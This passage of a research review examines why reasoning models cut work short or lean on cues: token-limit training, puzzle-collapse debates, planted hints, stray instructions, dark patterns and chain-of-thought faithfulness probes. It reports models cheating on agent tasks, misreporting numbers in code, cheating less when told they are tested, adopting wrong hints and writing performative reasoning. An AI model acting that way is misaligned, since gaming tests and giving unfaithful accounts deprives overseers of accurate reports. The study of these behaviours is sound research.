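A hard token limit during training works like an extreme length penalty. Length carries no penalty up to the limit, but an attempt that exceeds it loses the whole reward. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested how this affects a model that is later allowed more tokens. They trained three small models on mathematics problems under various limits and compared them with the original models on AIME 2024 and 2025. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

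| Model | Limit in training | Change at that limit | Change at the largest limit tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4k tokens | +34.8 | −30.2 (64k) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8k | +42.4 | −24.6 (64k) |
| Gemma4-E2B | 1k | +10.9 | −24.8 (16k) |
| Gemma4-E2B | 2k | +14.8 | −20.6 (16k) |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 1k | +23.3 | −25.4 (16k) |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 2k | +12.6 | −13.1 (16k) |

All 18 runs followed this pattern, which the researchers call budget internalization. With 64k tokens available, the original Qwen model wrote about 27,300 on average, while the version trained with a 4k limit wrote about 5,000. A developer who tested the models only at 4k would see a large improvement and miss the loss at 64k.

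Part of the improvement comes from the trained model finishing its answers within the token limit. With a 4k-token limit, the original Qwen ran out of tokens on every AIME problem. Forcing it to answer at that point raised its score by only 8.9 points, while training raised it by 34.8, so training also made the model better at using a small number of tokens on AIME. On GPQA-Diamond, forcing the original model to answer at 4k raised its score by 56.2 points, so its low score there came mostly from missing answers.

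The researchers also tried to make the 4k-trained model think longer by removing its answer and appending "Wait" up to four times. Its AIME score at 64k didn't change. They conclude that training had compressed the model's reasoning rather than just teaching it to stop early. The test is too weak to establish this, because the forced continuations added fewer than 3,000 tokens. The total was still far below the 27,300 the original model used, and rechecking an old answer a few times isn't the same as exploring for that long.

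Their other experiments come closer to the cause. Each changed one part of the training of Qwen3.5-4B, mostly with an 8k limit.

| Training | AIME accuracy at 8k | AIME accuracy at 64k |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Standard GRPO | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Added penalty near the limit | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Unfinished attempts ignored | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Unfinished attempts made to answer | 7.0% | 77.2% |
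| Easier problems (GSM8K) | 20.7% | 72.0% |
| Strong penalty for moving away from the original model | 32.4% | 70.1% |
| Imitating solutions that ended naturally within 4k | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| Imitating solutions cut off at 4k | 18.5% | 40.4% |

Most of these scores are uncertain by around ten points either way, and each variant had only one training run, so only the large differences are reliable. One large difference is between the last two rows, where the models were trained to imitate the model's own correct solutions, without reinforcement learning. All the solutions were about 4k tokens or shorter. Imitating solutions that ended naturally did no harm at 64k, but imitating ones that had been cut off roughly halved the score. Since both sets were short, the harm seems to come from examples in which an answer follows unfinished reasoning, which teach a model to answer before it has finished.

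Difficulty may explain part of the difference, because solutions that end naturally within 4k tokens are probably for easier problems. But difficulty can't fully explain the GRPO results, where the problems stayed the same and the treatment of unfinished attempts changed the 64k score by about 20 points. None of the variants kept both the gain at 8k and the original accuracy at 64k.

Outside competition mathematics, the loss was often small. At 64k, the version of Qwen trained with an 8k limit scored 2.2 points below the original on GPQA-Diamond and 1.0 point below on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. On the coding problems, it used an average of 8,310 tokens instead of 38,320. Much of the original model's thinking on these problems was evidently unnecessary.

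All three models are small, and the reinforcement learning used only GRPO and its variants. The largest commercial models may have been trained with much higher limits or several different ones, so the study shows how a model can learn to stop early but not how common this is.

### Less thinking on the hardest puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) that reasoning models thought less once puzzles became hard enough. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven disks take 127 moves and eight take 255.

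"The Illusion of Thinking" tested models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles of increasing size. As the puzzles grew, the models at first used more thinking tokens. Near the size at which accuracy fell to almost zero, they began to use fewer, although most were far below their token limit. The drop in tokens was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. The paper interprets this drop as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning models use extra computation.

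Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the puzzles required answers too long for the models to write. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 disks takes 82,000, more than the 64,000 available. The token limit can't explain the failures that began at seven or eight disks, where the list of moves takes about 2,500 tokens at most. Lawsen accepted this and argued that the models stop early even when they have tokens left. In another person's replication, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". If Lawsen is right, the models are still cutting their work short, but for a reason other than being unable to solve the puzzle.

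Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They almost always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although there were only a few trials. This shows that the models could produce the general method, which is widely published, but not that they could carry it out for hundreds of moves without a mistake.

Shojaee and colleagues answered the objection about length by pointing to where the mistakes occurred. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, too early for the answer's length to explain the failure. When they gave models the algorithm and asked them only to follow it, the failures still began at about the same puzzle size.

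This is a good reply to the claim about output limits, but it doesn't show that reasoning suddenly breaks down. A small, steady error rate would also make accuracy collapse as disks are added. If each move had a 99% chance of being right, a model would solve the seven-disk puzzle 28% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle almost never. The Apple team tested for accumulated errors by removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, and the model still failed at eight disks. That rules out random word choice as the main cause, but a network can get a disk's position wrong without any randomness.

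*BeyondBench* (2025) describes a case in which Qwen3-4B, a small model, stopped too early on a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle with thinking off. It made 22 correct moves and then an illegal one. After 63 moves it reported that the puzzle was finished, although the solution requires 127. A six-disk puzzle takes 63 moves, so the model may have been following a remembered solution to that smaller puzzle.

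Another objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat for three, but the original paper counted failures on those puzzles against the models. The Apple team has since dropped them, and points out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

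*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On solvable versions of River Crossing, the model reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four, which can take up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

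In the Tower of Hanoi test, Gemini had to give only a few moves per request, so no single answer was long. It still began to fail at around eight disks, which supports the Apple team's view that length wasn't the only problem. Total token use also fell, but partly because a run ended at its first mistake. Tokens per request are a better measure, and they fell too on the largest puzzles. But failing at a puzzle doesn't always go with thinking less. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress, yet they kept using many tokens.

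The fall in thinking is ambiguous evidence of laziness, because stopping is rational if more thinking has no chance of solving the puzzle. The Tower of Hanoi with eight disks has a known method that takes little thought at each move, and 64,000 tokens are plenty to check every position, which suggests that more thinking might have helped. But the models also failed when they were given the algorithm, so it might not have. Testing this would require making the same model think for longer on the same puzzle. The models also date from 2025, so their failure at eight disks doesn't show where the latest models fail.

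### Giving up on a task

A model acting as an agent can cut a task short by abandoning it or by taking a forbidden shortcut. *separating cheating and aversion in task gaming* describes an experiment in which the prompt told a model how many errors it had to fix. The model's decision to abandon the task closely tracked that number. It used the number as a cue for difficulty and never estimated how much work the repairs would take, although many small errors can take less work than one large one.

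Models may also try less when a shortcut is merely available. Goodhart Labs, which tests AI agents for cheating, reported in *Fable 5.2 Tries Less on Some Hard Tasks When a Shortcut is Available* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 tended to stop sooner on some tasks when there was a shortcut, even though it rarely took it. The sample was small and the effect did not appear on other tasks, so this may not be a general tendency.

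If the effect is real, the λ example doesn't explain it well, because there the model saves tokens by using the shortcut, whereas here it gave up the work without getting the answer. The shortcut may have made the task look like a test of honesty. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one environment, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%). Fable 5.2 might therefore treat an obvious shortcut as a sign that the task is a test, and stop once it has avoided the shortcut.

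On the lab's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Some of its cheating was easy to miss because it misreported the numbers used in its code. peralice calls the findings very tentative.

The extra material may also have shortened the work just by being there, as the Shakespeare passages did, even if it had offered no shortcut. A control could test this by replacing the shortcut with harmless text or files of the same length. If the model still stopped early, the shortcut itself wouldn't be the cause.

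## Whether stronger models do this more

A stronger model can solve more problems in the time it has, so it should need cues less often. But it should also be better at detecting a cue and working out which answer the cue suggests, so it may follow cues more often on problems it can't solve. There is evidence for both, partly because "stronger" can mean larger, newer or more accurate, and partly because the result may depend on how much thinking the experimenters allow.

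Both expectations can be right, since they concern different parts of the cue-driven share, u × g. Greater ability lowers u, the share of unsolved questions, and better cue detection raises g, the rate at which the model follows the cue on them. These invented numbers show what can happen when the stronger model has a lower u and a higher g:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Ample time | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
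| Tight limit | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |

The cue determines fewer of the strong model's answers than the weak model's with ample time, but more under the tight limit, even though neither model's g changes. The strong model had solved many of the questions by thinking for a long time, so the number it solves falls more under the limit. The cue determines more of the strong model's answers whenever the strong model's u is more than 0.4/0.9, or 44%, of the weak model's. That ratio is 33% with ample time and 63% under the limit. A comparison at a single thinking budget is therefore weak evidence about whether stronger models do this more.

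Accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the reversal, because a model can be more accurate than another and also more dependent on cues. Suppose the questions have four options, the cue marks a wrong one, and the models guess evenly when they neither solve the question nor follow the cue. Under the tight limit, the strong model would still score 51% and the weak one 32%.

### Planted cues in older models

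The claim that larger models are lazier goes back to 2023, when Tang and colleagues planted triggers in worked examples. They tested two GPT-2 models and four sizes of OPT, an open model family, and concluded that larger models were more likely to use the shortcut. Averaging OPT's drops in accuracy over their four datasets gives these figures, in percentage points:

| Model | Drop with a trigger word | Drop with a trigger sentence |
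|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| OPT-13B | 18.9 | 32.9 |

Only the largest model stands out with the word, and size makes hardly any difference with the sentence. On one dataset, of product reviews, the sentence even harmed the 13B model less than it did the smallest one.

The gap between the two GPT-2 models was larger. On three datasets, the trigger word lowered the smaller model's accuracy by one point on average and the larger model's by 34. But the smaller model was at chance even without the trigger, so it had apparently learned neither the task nor the shortcut from the examples. This fits the idea that following a cue takes some ability, but we can learn little from it about models that can do the task.

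*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a wider test called Shortcut Suite. A model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. In three of the datasets, the cue is overlapping wording. For example, "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" contains every word of "The actor encouraged the lawyer" but doesn't imply it.

We can roughly estimate the share of a model's answers that the cue drives by taking its accuracy on pairs where the overlap points to the right answer and subtracting its accuracy on pairs where the overlap misleads. The table shows this gap in percentage points for the three sizes of LLaMA2-Chat, averaged over the three datasets.

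| Prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no worked examples | 33 | 82 | 26 |
| Direct answer, with worked examples | 3 | 68 | 97 |
| Step by step, no worked examples | 25 | −2 | 25 |
| Step by step, with worked examples | 33 | 25 | 22 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts when they answer directly. But in their results, this reliance rises steadily with model size only when the prompt includes worked examples. Without examples, the 13B model did worst and the 70B model did best.

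The two rows with worked examples resemble the invented case, because the gap grows with size when the models answer directly and shrinks when they reason first. But the 7B model's 3-point gap isn't evidence of careful reading, because in that condition it scored 40% on ordinary sentence pairs, where guessing gets 33%. A preference for answering that one sentence follows from another would also produce a large gap, but it can't fully explain the 70B model's 97-point gap, since that model scored 58% on the ordinary pairs.

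Another test from the same year used subtler cues, such as a link between a review's writing style and its rating. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained models on reviews with these links and then reversed the links. They compared BERT, a small older model, with three Llama models and found that larger models were not always more resistant to the cues.

### Stray instructions and manipulative web pages

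Tests on newer models also give conflicting results on the effect of model size. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a task, such as translating a document, and hid three stray instructions in the document, for instance a leftover note asking for JSON output. A model passed only if it did the task properly and ignored all three. With thinking off, the pass rate in the Qwen3 family fell from 66% for the 0.6B model to 38% for the 235B model.

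Turning thinking on made results worse in the dense models, which have up to about 32 billion parameters and use their whole network for every token. It helped in all three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. One of those has 30 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the largest dense model, so total size can't explain the difference. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of size and architecture.

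They also measured how unlikely a distracted reply was under each model, relative to a good one. The ratio fell from 2.24 in the 0.6B model to 1.30 in the 32B model, which they interpret as larger models losing the ability to tell the two apart. But Qwen3-235B wrote the distracted replies, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the good ones. Larger Qwen models may write more like Qwen3-235B, which alone would lower the ratio.

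Size alone doesn't determine how a model behaves here. Extra training on this kind of task raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate from 60.0% to 75.5% when the main instruction came in the system prompt. Following a stray instruction also differs from lazy reasoning, since the model may do a lot of work to carry it out. The study is therefore evidence that larger models notice more cues, but weaker evidence that they skip more steps.

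*Lost in the Noise* tested models with distracting text that resembled the question. The size of a Qwen3 reasoning model made little difference to how far its average score fell, with a drop of 44% for the 4B model and 41% for the 30B one. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost slightly more than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, 38% against 35%. An 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost 81%, but that figure exaggerates its weakness because the average is a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can greatly reduce, and the model scored 0.8% on one of the eleven tests.

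*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) studied dark patterns, web designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend, such as a shopping basket with an expensive add-on already selected. The study varied model size and thinking separately.

| Model and setting | Dark pattern worked | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL, 3B | 38.5% | 11.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL, 72B | 73.7% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 256 thinking tokens | 37.6% | 16.4% |
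| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16,384 thinking tokens | 71.2% | 26.9% |

The researchers conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to dark patterns. But the weaker agents may not have got far enough to be fooled, since an agent that never reaches the checkout can't buy the add-on. In at least half of the 3B model's runs and at least 46% of Gemini's runs with 256 tokens, the agent neither completed the task nor triggered the dark pattern. Counting only the runs that reached the dark pattern would give a fairer comparison.

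In one example, extra thinking did harm. A pop-up urged the agent to buy "Air Fryer B". With 256 thinking tokens, Gemini dismissed it as marketing and chose another air fryer. With 16,000, it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the promotion might indicate a worthwhile product and bought it. Extra thinking doesn't always have this effect, since OpenAI's o3 fell for dark patterns about equally often at every effort setting.

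### Wrong hints and stronger models

Unlike the cues in *DECEPTICON* and the test of stray instructions, which call for an action, a hint suggests an answer. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-5.1 on 100 problems from a harder version of GSM8K, each with a wrong hint. GPT-5.1 was right on 76 and gave the hinted answer on 8. GPT-3.5 was right on 43 and never gave the hinted answer on these problems, although it gave it 24–32% of the time on easier ones.

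GPT-5.1 made fewer errors, but a third of them matched the hint, which looks like a stronger model with a lower u and a higher g. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, argues that a model needs considerable ability to construct a justification for a wrong hint. But in the eight failures, as the paper reads them, GPT-5.1 worked out the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong, and then gave the hinted number anyway. It had solved the problems, so the failures don't belong in u, and it hadn't justified the hint, so the paper's explanation doesn't fit either. The fault may lie in how the model reported its answer.

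Feng and colleagues come closer to measuring g, because they separated out the questions a model had originally got wrong. This table shows how often six models then adopted a user's wrong suggestion on those questions.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 45% |
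| o3-mini | 13% | 7% |

Claude and o3-mini, probably the strongest of the six models, followed the suggestion least when answering directly. This contradicts the expectation that g rises with strength. But with step-by-step reasoning, Claude followed the suggestion more than any other model did. So both g and the order of the models can change with the amount of thinking, whereas the invented example kept g fixed.

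The comparison is still rough. Each model got different questions wrong, and the ones a strong model misses are usually harder. The models also come from different companies and were trained differently. o3-mini is a reasoning model, so it may have reasoned before answering even when told to answer directly.

*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) covers a wider range of model sizes and disturbs the models' chains of thought in five ways. On a scale from 0 to 1, resistance to a planted arithmetic error rose by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in parameters. Resistance to a sycophantic disturbance rose by only 0.03, but it was already above 0.9 in the smallest models, so it had little room to improve. Size may have helped much more with arithmetic errors because more capable models can check the arithmetic.

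There is no clear trend over time either. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured how much models agreed with and flattered users, and found no substantial increase in newer models. Both measures depend partly on a model's manner, so they are only loosely related to whether it solves a problem or copies an answer.

The July 2026 hint tests don't clearly support either expectation, because newer models were not reliably better at ignoring wrong hints and the results don't separate u from g. DeepSeek-R1's low average position bias supports the expectation that stronger models need cues less, though the bias was larger in its longest chains of thought. GPT-6 Astra's strong direct answers also support it, since a model that solves more problems without writing out its reasoning has a lower u even under the tightest limit.

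### When shorter answers help larger models

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) seems to show that larger models do better with less room to reason. It tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models of up to 10 billion parameters outperformed models of about 70 billion or more by an average of 28.4 points.

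Hakim then gave those 115 problems to three small and four large models and asked for brief answers, for example under 50 words in mathematics. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell about three points from 84.4%, which cut the small models' lead from 44.2 points to 14.8. When the prompt allowed only a final answer, the lead was 7.8 points, but both groups did worse than with brief answers, so a little written reasoning helped.

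Despite the title, the large models overtook the small ones on only two of the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Small models' lead, normal answers | Small models' lead, brief answers |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K | 13.1 | −7.7 |

Part of the improvement may come from Hakim choosing problems on which the large models had done badly. The models always picked the most likely next token, so they would repeat a mistake if given the same prompt, but any new prompt gave them another chance to answer correctly. The small models lost only three points, however, and their unusually high scores should have fallen much further if this explained the whole improvement. Testing a prompt that changed the wording without asking for brevity would show how much of the gain came from shorter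 answers.

The choice of models also favours a large effect. Hakim selected the large models partly because they had a stronger tendency to overthink, and describes the result as an upper bound. Two of the four large models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, did not meet the study's own definition of "large". The experiment also left out the problems on which large models normally do better, where brief answers might have hurt their performance.

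Even if the effect is as large as reported, it concerns verbosity rather than shortcuts. Hakim planted no cues, so the results can't show whether a cue caused a wrong answer. If the large models had been failing because they skipped steps, asking for fewer words should have made them worse. Hakim classed 41% to 82% of a sample of their failures as over-reasoning, depending on the benchmark. Some long answers may have started from a misleading phrase, as with the birthday paradox, but testing this would require changing the phrase.

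### An experiment that could settle the question

No published experiment appears to vary model strength, thinking budget and a cue to the answer together. Yuan and colleagues came close with LLaMA2-Chat, and Su and colleagues with Qwen3, but both compared only thinking with not thinking. Neither study can show whether the models' ranking changes as the thinking budget shrinks, or at what point.

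A better experiment would use several sizes of one open model family, with the same architecture and kind of training. The questions would be new, with four options each, and range from easy to nearly impossible. Every model would answer each question without a hint, with a hint to the right option, and with a hint to a wrong one.

To leave out answers that would have matched the hint anyway, the experimenters could measure the effect of a hint to option X as *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) does:

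P(answer = X | hint) − P(answer = X | no hint)

Asking a model to think for a certain number of tokens wouldn't be enough to control how long it thinks. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret "some" and "or", controls thinking better by capping it while keeping the model's weights, prompt template and sampling settings the same. It plots each effect against the number of tokens the model actually used, and compares effort settings separately because they change the prompt as well as the thinking.

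When a model reached the cap, the program would prompt it for an immediate answer and count any missing answers separately. The experiment would also need several caps, because a single cap could be tight for some kinds of question and generous for others. On BIG-Bench Hard, Nie and colleagues found that thinking did as well as not thinking only once the limit reached between 512 and 2,048 tokens, depending on the task, and on some tasks it never did.

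Repeated runs without a hint would show which questions each model can solve at each cap, and so give u. To compare g fairly at a given cap, the experimenters would measure it only on questions that none of the models could solve at that cap. Otherwise the strongest model's g would come from harder questions than the other models' g. They would also check the questions a model reliably solves, in case a wrong hint changes those answers too, as it did for GPT-5.1.

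If g stayed level or fell as models got larger, stronger models would rely on cues less. If g rose but the cue-driven share still fell at every cap, larger models would follow cues more readily when stuck, but would get stuck rarely enough that they followed cues less overall. If larger models had a lower cue-driven share with ample time but a higher one under tight caps, as in the invented example, both expectations would be right, but at different budgets.

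With the invented numbers, the experiment would need roughly 350 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the 13-point difference under the tight limit, and about 1,350 to have the same chance of detecting the 6-point difference with ample time. A test with 100 questions, like the comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1, would usually miss both.

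## Whether the written reasoning is the computation that gives the answer

Accuracy can show how much a model depends on a cue, but not what its chain of thought contributed. The model may have worked the problem out in the text, or it may have settled on an answer first and then written a justification. To judge this, we need to know whether the text causes the answer, whether it is faithful, meaning only that it states the real reasons for the answer, and whether the computation behind the answer is sound.

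Each of these can be true without the others. In the coat problem, the right answer is 108 dollars, but a professor's hint might point to 105.

| What the model does | Text causes the answer | Text states the real reasons | Computation is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hint leads it to write that the discounts add up to 30%, and it takes 105 from that line | Yes | No | No |
| It settles on 105 because of the hint, then writes that it is following the professor | No | Yes | No |
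| It works out 108 inside the network, then writes that it tried each option in turn | No | No | Yes |

Editing the number in the text would change the answer only in the first case. So a researcher who found that edits made no difference would learn nothing about whether the model was honest or had done the arithmetic.

### Truncation, corruption and probing

Truncation can also test whether the written reasoning affects the answer. In forced answering, the researcher cuts off the chain of thought after each sentence and makes the model answer at that point. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the rest of the reasoning didn't change the answer.

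Corruption means putting a mistake into the written reasoning. In the coat problem, a researcher might replace "150 less 20% is 120" with "150 less 20% is 130". A model that continues from this line gets 117 and probably picks 120, the nearest option. A model that still answers 108 either didn't use the line or corrected the mistake, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

In probing, a researcher trains a probe to predict the model's final answer from its hidden states, then applies it partway through new chains of thought. If the probe does much better than chance, the states contain information about the answer, but the model may not use this information and may still change its answer.

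None of these methods shows whether the written reasoning states the model's real reasons for its answer. Tests with planted hints come closer, because the experimenter knows one of those reasons.

### The 2023 tests and model size

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, truncated and corrupted the chains of thought that a 175-billion-parameter model wrote for eight multiple-choice tasks. The chains averaged only four sentences. The table shows four of the tasks. Its last two columns give scores for how much the answer depended on the text, where 0 means the answer never changed.

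| Task | Direct accuracy | Accuracy with reasoning | Score, truncation | Score, added mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on ARC-Easy. On LogiQA, it changed many answers without improving accuracy overall.

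The researchers also replaced the chain of thought with rows of dots, which didn't raise accuracy. Rewording the chain of thought left accuracy about the same. The benefit therefore seemed to come from the content of the text, not from extra computation or a code hidden in the wording. The result with dots doesn't hold for every later model, since filler tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores on multi-hop questions.

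To study model size, Lanham and colleagues compared each model's direct answer with its answer after reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. They concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most tasks.

This measure can't support that conclusion by itself, because two right answers always agree. On ARC-Easy, the large model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning. With only 4% wrong in each case, the two sets of answers had to agree on at least 92% of the questions, even if the model had solved every problem from scratch in its written reasoning.

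Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three open model families and found similar trends under some conditions. But the weaker models' answers often agreed only because those models favoured the same letter each time. After they corrected for this, the measure closely tracked accuracy (R² = 0.74), and they doubt that it measures faithfulness. The size result is better evidence that larger models need written steps less often on a given set of questions.

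### Answers that researchers can read early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes and forced answering to look for the point at which DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B settle on an answer. They also used another language model, the monitor, to check whether the text so far indicated a final answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the probes and forced answers often matched the final answer from the beginning, well before the monitor could predict it. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually as the model wrote.

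The researchers summarised this with a value that compares how quickly the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose. A value near zero means that they rose together. For R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so it differed less between easy and hard questions.

They call text "performative" if the model writes it after becoming confident of an answer that it hasn't yet revealed. In one history question, the probe's confidence was over 90% from the start, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In a Python question from the same benchmark, however, the probe first favoured an answer based on Python 2, and its prediction changed when the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

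Signs of hesitation in the text partly reflected real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 R1 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Those responses contained reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking less than half as often per step as the others. But the researchers found no consistent link between when the model backtracked and when the probe's prediction shifted.

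In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made several smaller models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning. This table shows how often the answer stayed the same throughout, from the direct answer to the end of the reasoning.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 67.9% | 56.1% |
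| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 31.2% | 9.9% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 60.1% | 74.7% |
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 99.0% | 87.3% |

The paper's main result is that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries. That average includes tool selection, where the answer almost never changed. On numeric problems, the answer changed about 80% of the time.

Qwen3-4B also wrote an average of 760 tokens after its last change of answer. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to stop the reasoning early, which saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Many of the 760 tokens were evidently unnecessary, but they can't all count as waste, because checking an answer can be useful even if the answer doesn't change. Also, nobody can know that a change was the last one until the reasoning ends. On numeric problems, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed about seven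 times on average, often switching briefly and then switching back.

### What the probe detects

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, argue that a probe meant to detect a model's decision may instead detect the option the model will mention next. When a model compares several options in its text, the hidden state just before an option's name has to contain the information needed to write that name.

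Separate probes were trained to predict the next option mentioned and the final answer, and both were applied just before the model first named a wrong option. On a synthetic logic task with Qwen3.5-4B, the probes identified the next option 96.6% of the time (23.4% by guessing) and the final answer 22.1% of the time (18.6% by guessing). The probe could reliably predict the final answer only when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, the probe was right 18.2% of the time, and one token before, it was right 85.7% of the time.

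The researchers also tried to reproduce the early decoding on MMLU-Redux with a distilled 7B version of R1. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, their probe was right 29.4% of the time, while always guessing the most common letter would have been right 26.7% of the time. They don't present this as contradicting Boppana and colleagues, because the model was much smaller and the probe saw only 64 tokens at a time.

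A later experiment in the same paper supports early decoding. It used Qwen3-8B on MMLU and a probe that covered all the preceding text. The probe predicted the final answer much better than it predicted which option the model would mention next, and it beat its baseline by 40 percentage points even before the model had referred to any option. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so it was detecting what the model would answer and hadn't simply learned to solve the questions.

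In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a weaker early signal. On tasks that combine many small steps, such as finding whether a digit occurs an even number of times in a list, their probes could read the answer only near the end, once the model had finished counting. On other tasks they found a coarse early signal, which they call a "pattern-matching gist", but it was less accurate than the model's direct answer.

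Results on arithmetic are similar. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a probe read the final answer 17.9% of the time before the chain of thought and 95–100% of the time within it. The paper's own repeat of the measurement gave 32% before the chain of thought, but its further tests gave no evidence that the model had worked out the intermediate result before it started writing.

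These results conflict less than they seem to, because probes tend to find an early answer mainly on questions that the model can largely answer directly. On the synthetic task used by Han and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B got 51.1% right with written reasoning but did no better than chance when answering directly, so there was probably no early answer for a probe to find. This can't be the whole explanation, since the studies also differ in their models, their probes and when they measured.

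### Why an early answer need not be lazy

A model can have an early answer because it knows the fact or has already done the calculation. If it can apply both discounts in one forward pass, it has the answer of 108 dollars before it writes anything. The text that follows may be a check or an explanation for the user, and reaching the answer first doesn't make it worse. Boppana and colleagues found that the answer was readable earlier in the full-sized R1 than in smaller distilled versions, and they think this is likely because the larger model knows more.

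A model can rely on a shallow cue even when its answer appears late in the reasoning. It may work on a problem for several pages, fail to solve it, and then copy the answer choice that the prompt attributes to a professor. The timing of the answer doesn't show how the model got it, so researchers have to change the cue or the numbers in the problem and see which change alters the answer.

Dang and colleagues collected 64 direct answers to each question and took the most common one as the model's first guess. On hard problems, that guess is usually wrong and the reasoning moves far from it. The table compares the accuracy of the first guess with the accuracy after reasoning.

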